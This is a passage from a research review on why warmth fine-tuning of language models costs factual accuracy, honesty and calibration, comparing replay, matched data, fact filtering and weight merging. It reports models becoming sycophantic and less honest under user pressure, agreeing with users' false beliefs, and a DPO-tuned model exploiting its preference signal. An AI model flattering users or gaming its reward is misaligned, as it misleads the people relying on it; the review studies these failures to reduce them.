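On-policy training may not be enough to protect accuracy. The empathy experiment by Shi and colleagues used GRPO, which is on-policy, and the model still lost six points on TriviaQA. A lower learning rate may also help, if the difference in timescales that Luo and colleagues found in their artificial grammar extends to tone.

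For calibration, the choice of original model matters as much as the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty preserves probabilities, so it should protect token confidence more directly than a method that protects only the top answer. But most tone training starts from an instruct model that is already overconfident. If training left the instruct version of Gemma-3-12B unchanged, its ECE on MMLU-Pro would still be 0.53.

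## Does changing the training data help?

Changing the training data can prevent much of the forgetting that fine-tuning causes, though most of the evidence comes from models trained on mathematics, code or new facts. In the main experiment on tone, better-matched data kept factual accuracy close to its original level, but uniformly warm training still made all three models less honest under pressure.

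A developer can change the data in four ways:

- **Replay:** mixing in general data so that the model keeps practising its old abilities.
- **Matching:** choosing training examples that resemble the tasks the model has to do well.
- **Varying the tone:** using warm responses only where warmth suits the request.
- **Filtering:** leaving out responses that state facts the model doesn't know.

### How replay offsets a conflicting gradient

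If a share *p* of the training examples are replay data, the loss becomes

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{tone}} + p\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

and a small step at learning rate η changes the factual loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{fact}} \approx -\eta\,\bigl[(1-p)\,g_{\text{fact}}\cdot g_{\text{tone}}+p\,g_{\text{fact}}\cdot g_{\text{replay}}\bigr]$$

When tone training conflicts with the facts, the first product is negative. Replay helps if the second product is positive and *p* is large enough to outweigh the conflict.

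In the earlier example with two weights, the factual gradient was (0.6, 0.8), the tone gradient was (1, −1) and their product was −0.2. Suppose the replay data has the same gradient as the facts, so that the second product is 1. The two terms then cancel when one example in six is replay, and the combined gradient points in the same direction as the one gradient projection produced. Projection recalculates its correction at every step, whereas with replay the developer picks *p* in advance and hopes it suits the whole run.

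A larger share of replay examples lowers the factual loss, but only if the steps are small. With one example in three as replay and the curvature of 10 used before, a step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the factual loss by about 0.0015, while a step at 0.1 raises it by about 0.026. The loss doesn't change at a learning rate of about 0.044.

Real replay data fits this case less well, because its gradient only partly matches that of any particular fact. If the replay text is the model's own writing, its average gradient also starts at zero, because the model already predicts that text as well as it can. Replay then doesn't oppose the first step of tone training, but its opposition grows as the model's outputs drift.

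### How much replay is enough?

Developers have for years mixed earlier training data into fine-tuning, a method called replay. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF to recover skills the model had lost. Estimates of how much replay data a developer needs still range from 1% to 60%.

The low figure comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text with up to 5% pretraining data mixed in. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and this formula fitted it closely:

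$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}}+E$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of new text, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay works as if it gave the model more weights for its old knowledge. Under the formula, small models also forget more, which is consistent with the warmth experiments, where fine-tuning seemed to do general damage to the smallest models.

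Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. Their own constants give a less tidy answer. The table shows how much of the first term remains at different shares of replay:

| Fine-tuning text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| Company emails | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Court opinions | 83% | 37% | 13% |

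One per cent replay nearly eliminates this forgetting for mathematics problems, which differ a lot from ordinary web text, but more than a quarter of it remains for emails. Replay also does not change the constant *E*, though *E* is small.

The high figure comes from Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on a billion tokens of mathematics and pretraining text in varying proportions. The model improved most at mathematics with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but its MMLU score fell under those settings. About 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between the two. They also measured the break-even learning rate, above which a single step on the mixture raises the loss on another task. That measurement, which required no full training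 runs, had suggested about 70% pretraining text.

The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Loss on web text is averaged over every token, and few of those tokens are the names and dates that answer factual questions. A model could therefore predict web text almost as well as before and still miss more questions on MMLU. For a developer who cares about facts, 1% is a good starting point for an experiment, but it can't be assumed to be safe.

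### The type of replay matters too

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the wrong kind of replay can do harm. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured its average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Because Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining data, they tried replacing it with either text from another model's pretraining data (OLMo 3) or text that Llama wrote when given only the marker that opens a document. Llama's text included the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

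With either substitute, a KL penalty that kept Llama's predictions on the replay text close to its original ones almost completely prevented forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training forces the model to learn a second new kind of text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its predictions.

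The same problem could affect tone training. A developer who mixes in another company's chat logs as "general data" may add to the damage. Shi and colleagues' small models got worse when trained on such logs, which were ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT's original responses.

A KL penalty on replay text also avoids part of the trade-off described in the last section. There, the penalty applied to the warm responses themselves, so a penalty strong enough to protect "Canberra" also suppressed the friendly "Oh". In an experiment on mathematics, Marek and colleagues gave replay ten times the weight of the new task, and the model still learned the task. But they could cleanly separate the replay text from the text for the new task, whereas a developer usually wants a warm tone in factual answers too. Replay text that looks nothing like a chat would probably not affect the tone, but it might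 not protect the facts in a chat.

Limited capacity is unlikely to be an obstacle to replay. Marek and colleagues found that replay couldn't fully prevent forgetting in tiny models, but those models had already absorbed about as much text as they could hold, and learning a tone takes very little capacity by comparison.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can strengthen the new behaviour, although developers may worry that it will dilute it. In models with 150 million weights, adding general text improved performance on the new task as much as increasing the task data by a factor of up to 1.87. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, and replaying ordinary chat data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. The benefit was greatest when the new material was rare in pretraining, and it disappeared when the model had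 already seen most of that material. Friendly conversation is common on the web, so a model tuned for warmth might gain little from replay, though none of these experiments trained a model on tone.

### Matching the data to the tasks

Shi and colleagues blamed the losses in their ShareGPT experiment on a mismatch between rambling chats and short test questions. To check this, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from ten sources, chosen to match the abilities they tested. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each prompt. One was always warm, and the other (the "adaptive" version) used a tone that depended on the source:

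| Tone | Share of examples | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.6% | Mathematics, logic and law |
| Professional | 29.1% | Medicine and safety |
| Warm | 16.7% | Mental health |
| Firm | 14.6% | Prompts that invite sycophancy |

They trained the same three models with the same settings as before. The table gives the change from each original model in percentage points, with the warm ShareGPT version for comparison.

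| Model | Test | ShareGPT, warm | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | −9 | 0 | −3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | −6 | 0 | +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MASK | −8 | −23 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | −9 | −3 | +3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MASK | +34 | −9 | +20 |
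| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | GSM8K | −23 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TruthfulQA | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | TriviaQA | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | MASK | −11 | −13 | −6 |

In all three models, warm training reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA less with the matched data than with ShareGPT. Llama's nine-point loss on TruthfulQA disappeared. Shi and colleagues also point out that Llama's loss on GSM8K shrank from 14 points to 1, but the 14-point loss came from training on ChatGPT's original responses. The warm ShareGPT version had gained 2 points, so the new data made no real difference to Llama's mathematics.

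Part of the improvement could come from training on questions very like some of the test questions, since the examples came from the training portions of ten source datasets, including GSM8K and MedQA. That can't explain the results on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which were not among those sources.

Other differences are harder to rule out. The matched set has less than a third as many examples, so training took about 150 steps instead of about 500. GPT-4o wrote all of its responses from scratch, while the warm ShareGPT responses were rewrites of old ChatGPT text. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a model on a version of the matched data without a special tone, though they had said the original warmth study needed that control.

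The models were also much less warm than after training on ShareGPT. On the counselling test, scored out of 5, Llama rose from 3.47 to 3.61 after warm training on the matched data, compared with 4.28 after warm training on ShareGPT. Qwen3-8B fell from 3.95 to 3.56. The test has only 100 distinct questions, so it may have missed some of the warmth. But if the training barely changed the models' tone, its small effect on their factual accuracy is unsurprising.

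On TriviaQA, emotional wording lowered the scores of the warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek-R1 by at most a point more than it lowered the originals' scores. The large gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users did not appear, though these models may not have been warm enough to show it.

### What uniform warmth did to honesty

The matched data did not help on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. Uniformly warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and each model did worse than after warm training on ShareGPT.

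The adaptive versions did better than the warm versions every time. This comparison is cleaner than any between the matched data and ShareGPT, because the warm and adaptive versions had the same prompts, writer and settings. The gap is 29 points in Qwen3-8B and 15 in Llama, both too large to put down to chance on 125 questions. The 7-point gap in DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance.

The paper's results give some support to the abstract's claim that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is," but only for accuracy on plain questions. The uniformly warm versions did at least as well as the adaptive ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA in every model, so warmth did no visible harm there. The claim doesn't hold up for honesty, because better-matched data failed to prevent the loss and changing the tone reduced it. The body of the paper qualifies this claim, attributing the ShareGPT losses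 to both the data and the choice of tone.

The stronger claim could still be true. The adaptive data includes firm responses to users who are wrong, so it may have taught models to resist pressure, and plain fine-tuning without any warmth might have lowered honesty just as much. Adding plain fine-tuning as a control would settle this.

Varying the tone did not eliminate sycophancy either. Even with about 700 firm examples, adaptive training only raised the share of questions on which Llama did not side with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%. Warm training left that share at 3.7%, while the system prompt that put accuracy first raised it to 22.8% without any training. Adaptive training also had drawbacks, including an 11-point drop in Llama's score on a coding test, where the warm version gained 7 points.

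Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source, which they acknowledge is coarse. A single message can need more than one tone. Someone frightened about a parent's chest pain who asks whether coughing will help is asking a medical question, expressing fear and possibly repeating a false belief. Any single tone would fail to address part of that message.

### Leaving out unfamiliar facts

If learning new facts damages what a model already knows, a developer could remove the training responses that contain facts the model doesn't know. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction examples.

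Their method has a base model answer each instruction several times. If its answers agree with one another, it probably knows the subject. A second model then groups the answers by meaning and finds the group that the training response belongs to. If eight out of ten answers mean the same as the training response, the response counts as familiar. If none do, the response probably contains something the base model doesn't know.

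Selecting by familiarity alone reduced false statements but made the models worse at following instructions, perhaps because the most familiar examples are also the dullest. Si and colleagues therefore ranked examples by familiarity and quality together. They measured the share of factual claims in generated biographies that a reference source supported:

| Training data | Supported claims |
|---|---|
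| All of Alpaca | 42.4% |
| 5% chosen by three other filters | 47.9% to 48.2% |
| 5% chosen by familiarity and quality | 50.3% |
| 10% chosen by familiarity and quality | 46.8% |
| 15% chosen by familiarity and quality | 45.9% |

Filters that ignored familiarity produced a gain of nearly six points, so familiarity seems to account for only about two points of the eight-point gain. The benefit also shrank as the selection grew, so a developer who needs many examples would benefit less.

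An easier option is to change the order of the training examples. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about unknown people and saved a small batch of known facts for the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model answered questions almost as well as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped much less, and the late batch helped even when it was only 5% of the data. It also protected types of fact that it didn't include, so it must do more than refresh particular answers. Nobody has tried ending tone training this way. The final batch would presumably need warm wording too, or the model might drift back to its old tone.

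Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the doubtful responses and reduce how much confidence the model learns from them. They give each sentence a risk score, which is higher when its claims have weak support, and pass that score on to sentences that depend on it. On the words that carry a risky claim, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell = -\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word in the training response. Ordinary SFT always pushes that probability up. The penalty pushes it down, in proportion to the risk. This is one of the few changes to the training data that deals with overconfidence directly, and Xu and colleagues report better factual scores in several models without much loss of general ability.

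As a safeguard, the method drops the penalty when scaling down a word's probability in line with its risk would make a different word the most likely. Suppose a model gives the training answer a probability of 90% and its nearest rival 8%. A claim with a risk score of 0.3 gets the penalty, but one with a score above about 0.5 gets none. The model can therefore go on learning the most doubtful claims at full strength.

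For warmth fine-tuning, filtering out unfamiliar facts would probably help only modestly, since they are unlikely to be the main problem. A developer could also avoid most unfamiliar facts by having the model answer each prompt itself and then rewriting those answers in a warmer tone. The training data would then include the model's own mistakes, which someone would have to remove.

### Warm examples that correct the user

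Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on responses that are kind while disagreeing with the user, which none of these methods directly teaches. Such a response to the user who hopes that coughing can stop a heart attack might say how frightening the thought must be, then state plainly that coughing won't help and that the user should call an ambulance.

The earlier mixture of characters shows why this could work. Suppose a model starts with 88% of its weight on a neutral expert, 10% on a supportive friend and 2% on a kind doctor. The friend agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and the other two agree 5% of the time, so the model agrees 7.5% of the time. The friend and the doctor are each ten times as likely as the expert to give each warm response. After training on ten warm responses that involve no false belief, the expert has almost no weight left and the friend still has five times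 the doctor's weight. The model now agrees with false beliefs 26% of the time.

If each of the ten responses also corrects a false belief, the friend becomes a less likely author. The doctor gets about 81% of the weight, and the model agrees about 10% of the time. With twenty such responses, it agrees close to 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why ordinary warm examples don't help a model tell whether a kind author would agree with a false belief.

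No published experiment seems to have trained a model on warm corrections and then counted its factual errors. The closest is by Cheung and Yang, who rewrote users' messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with responses they describe as warm and de-escalating. This separated warmth from going along with an agreeable user. The training made models harder to talk into harmful answers, but the experiment tested safety rather than factual accuracy, and a hostile user poses a different challenge from a sad one with a mistaken belief.

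Pandey successfully trained Mistral-7B to disagree with false claims, which is encouraging for the sycophancy half of the problem, although the training did not involve warmth.

Anthropic's experience with Claude, described earlier, suggests that examples alone may not be enough for such lessons to carry over to new situations. A model that has learned to correct people gently about heart attacks may still agree with them when they are wrong about history. It might help to include responses that explain why a good friend would correct the mistake, and to test the model on subjects and moods the examples didn't cover.

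## Does averaging model weights restore calibration?

Averaging an instruct model's weights with those of its base model makes it less overconfident, and sometimes more accurate. But the averaged model follows instructions less well and does worse on a toxicity test. This technique, called model merging, is applied after training and needs no more data, so it is easier to try than replay or a KL penalty. For a model tuned for tone, the natural model to merge with is the instruct model it came from. Searches of research preprints found no study that tested this merge and measured factual errors or calibration.

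### How merging works

The simplest method is linear interpolation. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones, the merged weights are

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_1$$

A coefficient λ of 0 gives the original model, and a λ of 1 gives the tuned one. If training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, that weight becomes 0.50 at λ = 0.5 and 0.58 at λ = 0.9.

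Spherical interpolation follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, so the merged weights don't shrink in size. DARE-TIES combines two methods that modify the changes training made to the weights. DARE drops a random share of these changes and scales up the rest to compensate. TIES discards the smallest changes and, when a developer merges several tuned models, keeps only those that agree in direction.

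Merging is even simpler after LoRA. The tuned matrix is *W*₀ + *BA*, so the developer only has to scale down the added part to get the merged matrix, *W*₀ + λ*BA*. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) describes this rescaling for a model that answers questions about sound. The same method would work for the four open models in the warmth experiment.

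If two models differ only in their last layer, merging them averages the raw scores they give each answer. Suppose the original model favours Canberra as Australia's capital and the tuned one favours Sydney:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Tuned model | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 49% | 47% | 4% |

The merged model gives its top answer a much lower probability than the tuned model does, and that answer is correct again. Temperature scaling could have lowered the tuned model's 75% but would have left Sydney as its top answer. A real merge changes every layer, and the layers aren't linear, so the merged model's scores are not simply the average of the other two models' scores.

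### Why the points in between still work

Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that does no better than guessing. The proposed reason that merging works anyway is linear mode connectivity, which means that error doesn't rise along the straight line between two sets of weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the height of any barrier on that line:

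$$\text{barrier}=\max_{\lambda}\,\text{error}\bigl(\theta(\lambda)\bigr)-\frac{\text{error}(\theta_0)+\text{error}(\theta_1)}{2}$$

Researchers trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same pictures in different random orders. When the two copies of a larger network were trained separately from the start, averaging their final weights produced a useless network. When the copies shared the first 3% of training for one network, or the first 20% for another, the average was almost as accurate as the copies themselves. It seems two networks can be averaged successfully if they share enough of their early training.

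A tuned model shares all of the original's training, so the two should be good candidates for averaging. However, Frankle and colleagues compared two models trained from the same starting point, not a model and its fine-tuned version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested the second case, also with images, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Each averaged model was at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. This may depend on the kind of fine-tuning, since *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its method may move the weights out of the region where such averages work.

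Linear mode connectivity is also a claim about errors, and models along a path can avoid extra errors without being better calibrated. Hu and colleagues, whose merges of base and instruct models are the main evidence here, suggest that instruction tuning moves a model into a narrow valley of the loss, where it is very confident, and that merging moves it back toward the base model's broader valley. This is their interpretation, and they have no formal theory of why some merged models outperform both of the models they were made from.

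### Earlier uses in image models and RLHF

Wortsman and colleagues wanted to fine-tune a model without making it less accurate on images unlike the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five harder sets, including sketches and paintings, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally (λ = 0.5) gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the harder sets, higher than either model alone.

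They think the two models complemented each other. When they tuned only the last layer, the original model was more confident on the unusual images and the tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so each model's predictions tended to prevail where it was stronger. If an instruct model is over 90% confident in nearly every answer, its predictions might prevail even where the base model is right.

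In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT conversations and then applied RLHF. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension. They then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF and compared the results with those of early stopping, penalties on the weights and outputs, LoRA and replay. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old skills than nearly all the alternatives. Replay beat it only on reading comprehension, even when replay used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

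Lin and colleagues also found that averaging only the first third of the layers could improve both the reward and the test scores. Their refined method therefore gives each third its own coefficient. On the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-β, it had these effects:

| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Responses preferred to GPT-4's | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.5 | 38.9 |
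| Common sense | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.6 | 37.2 |

The gains are small, but merging didn't cost the model anything on these measures. Nobody in that study measured calibration.

In a more extreme example, *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) added a LoRA update trained with DPO to a speech model. At full strength, the update sometimes led the model to exploit the preference signal at the expense of faithful output. Scaling the update to a quarter of its strength kept most of its benefit and reduced this problem.

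### What merging did to calibration

Hu and colleagues merged each of seven base models with its developer's instruct version, at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows some of their best results with spherical interpolation. Linear interpolation gave nearly the same figures for the Gemma models.

| Model | Test | λ | Merged accuracy | Instruct accuracy | Merged ECE | Instruct ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
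| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.9 | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.074 | 0.198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA | 0.7 | 33.0% | 29.1% | 0.065 | 0.320 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro | 0.4 | 44.3% | 39.8% | 0.219 | 0.533 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MMLU-Pro | 0.5 | 51.9% | 47.8% | 0.219 | 0.478 |

The two Gemma models gained more than four points of accuracy over their instruct versions and about two points over their base models. MMLU-Pro has around 12,000 questions, so these gains are not due to chance. Llama's 0.3-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard means little by itself, and its 3.9-point gain on GPQA could be partly due to chance, because that test has only a few hundred distinct questions.

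Hu and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models. This holds in the Gemma family, where the 4B model gained only about one point. But in the Qwen family, the 3B model gained five points on MMLU-Pro, while the 7B model gained less than three.

The paper describes no separate questions for choosing the coefficient, so the best results were selected and reported on the same test data. Picking the highest of nine noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. This matters most for Llama, whose best coefficient was 0.9 on one test and 0.7 on another. It hardly matters for the two larger Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where every merge from 0.1 to 0.9 was more accurate than the instruct model.

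A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the coefficient in advance. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5, which had these effects on MMLU-Pro and on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum length:

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | ECE, instruct | ECE, merged | IFEval, instruct | IFEval, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.8 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 70% | 35% |
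| Gemma-3-12B | +4.3 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 77% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 41% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.6 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 71% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 73% | 24% |

ECE fell by at least half in all seven models, and accuracy rose in six. But all seven lost between 16 and 49 points on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and a chatbot that follows only half of its instructions is not very useful even if it is well calibrated. The models also lost 8 to 20 points on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

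The larger Gemma models are still very overconfident after the merge, with an ECE above 0.2. Temperature scaling could lower the ECE further, but merging also changes what the model writes. On SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people will spread their answers across a set of options, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base model. Hu and colleagues did not measure stated confidence.

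### The cost to safety, and a sudden jump

Hu and colleagues also ran ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which a higher score is safer. The instruct version of Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and its base model scored 43.2. The merge at 0.5 scored 43.3, losing nearly all of the instruct model's advantage. Merging lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.8 to 58.5. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

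They argue that a merged model is never less safe than a base model that anyone can already download, but several Qwen merges scored one or two points below the base model. The argument is also about what a malicious person could obtain, while a developer running a public chatbot needs to know what it will write to ordinary users.

Much of the change in these scores happens as λ drops from 1 to 0.9, the last tenth of the path between the two models. Over that range, Llama's ECE on GPQA falls from 0.320 to 0.080 and its IFEval score falls from 73% to 39%. Over the other nine-tenths, ECE falls by only another 0.02. The Llama merge with the striking result on BIG-Bench Hard had therefore already lost almost half of its IFEval score for following instructions. Gemma-3-12B's ToxiGen score also drops by 28 points between λ = 1 and 0.9.

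Hu and colleagues don't explain the jump. A small change in weights might have changed the models' behaviour abruptly, or the jump might come from a difference in testing, for example if the instruct models ran inside their chat template and the merged models did not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by 0.05, much less than 0.24, though they used a different test and version of ECE.

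Testing a merge at λ = 0.99 would help settle this. Its weights would be almost identical to the instruct model's, so if it scored like the merge at λ = 0.9, the testing procedure would be the likely cause.

The Gemma results are safer because they compare only merged models and so don't depend on the jump. As λ decreases from 0.9 to 0.5, ECE on MMLU-Pro falls steadily, from 0.430 to 0.265 in the 12B model and from 0.341 to 0.219 in the 27B model.

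### Merging a model tuned for tone

Merging with a base model probably loses much of the IFEval score because the base model was never trained to hold a conversation. The developer of a warm model would instead merge it with the instruct model it was fine-tuned from. Both already follow instructions, as both of Lin and colleagues' models did, so this merge should lower the IFEval score much less.

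It can also restore less calibration, because it can undo only the harm from tone tuning, not the instruct model's own overconfidence. A developer who also wanted the base model's calibration would have to merge all three models, using a second coefficient, and would probably lose some instruction-following again.

One advantage of averaging is that the developer doesn't need to know what caused the extra errors. If Shi and colleagues are right that the conversations caused them, rather than the warmth, scaling down the whole update still reduces them. But it also reduces the warmth, so averaging is useful only if errors fall faster than warmth does.

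To find out, a researcher could measure average warmth *W* and the error rate *E* at each coefficient and convert both to shares of the total change:

$$w(\lambda)=\frac{W(\lambda)-W(0)}{W(1)-W(0)},\qquad e(\lambda)=\frac{E(\lambda)-E(0)}{E(1)-E(0)}$$

Plotting *e* against *w* gives a curve from (0, 0), the original model, to (1, 1), the warm one. On the diagonal, added error rises in proportion to added warmth, and a developer could get the same result by sending each message at random to one model or the other. Merging helps if the curve falls below the diagonal. Suppose the original model gets 20% of questions wrong and the warm one 28%. A merge with half the added warmth would get 24% wrong if it were on the diagonal, so getting only 21% wrong would be an improvement.

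The shape of the curve depends on how narrowly the warm model misses its questions. Suppose the right answer led by *m* in the original model's raw scores, and a wrong answer leads by *d* in the warm model's. If the gap changes evenly with the coefficient, the wrong answer takes over at

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{m}{m+d}$$

If the correct answer leads by 3 in the original model and trails by 1 in the warm model, the merged model keeps it on top until λ = 0.75. If it leads by 1 and trails by 3, that limit falls to 0.25. Merging should therefore recover well-known facts that the warm model narrowly gets wrong, but do little for facts the original model was less sure of.

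However, much of the warmth may also appear only at higher values of λ. If the original model opens with "Oh" 1% of the time and the warm one 90%, and the log-odds change evenly, the merged model does so 23% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. At 0.75, the model would therefore keep about two-thirds of its new openings and still answer correctly wherever the correct answer's lead in the original model was more than three times its deficit in the warm one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the lost questions meet this condition, which nobody has measured.

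In the closest experiment, Sun, Baek and Kim (*Personality Vector*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations that displayed a high or low level of one of five personality traits, including agreeableness and extraversion. They then added each change in weights to the original model, scaled by factors from 0.1 to 2. To measure the traits, they interviewed the merged models with a personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

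Trait scores rose with the coefficient, with a correlation above 0.9, and kept rising when the coefficient exceeded 1, while AlpacaEval scores stayed stable. When Hu and colleagues scaled up the whole instruct update in the same way, Gemma-3-12B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 39.8% to 11.6% at a coefficient of 2. Changing a model's personality thus seems to be a much gentler update than turning a base model into an assistant, and results from one kind of merge may be a poor guide to the other.

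Sun and colleagues found evidence that a developer can adjust warmth fairly smoothly, but they didn't test factual accuracy or calibration. They also found that the original and tuned models had similar internal states on mathematics problems, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the answers were equally good.

The results don't favour trying to subtract agreeableness from a warm model while keeping its friendly voice. Subtracting the high-agreeableness change from the original Llama lowered its agreeableness from 4.24 to 2.60, but subtracting the low-agreeableness change also lowered it, to 3.60, when it should have gone up. The same happened with the other four traits. All the changes overlapped, and Sun and colleagues think subtracting any of them also removes some general conversational ability. The merged models began to give disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

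The experiment on warmth would need little computing power. A researcher could scale down the LoRA matrices of Ibrahim and colleagues' open models in ten steps and repeat the original tests at each step, recording confidence as well as errors. The researcher could choose the coefficient using half of the questions and report the result on the other half.

Merging would also have to work better than training for less time. Like a merged model, a copy saved earlier in the same training run is less warm than the final model and perhaps more accurate. If that copy made no more errors than a merged model of equal warmth, there would be no reason to merge.
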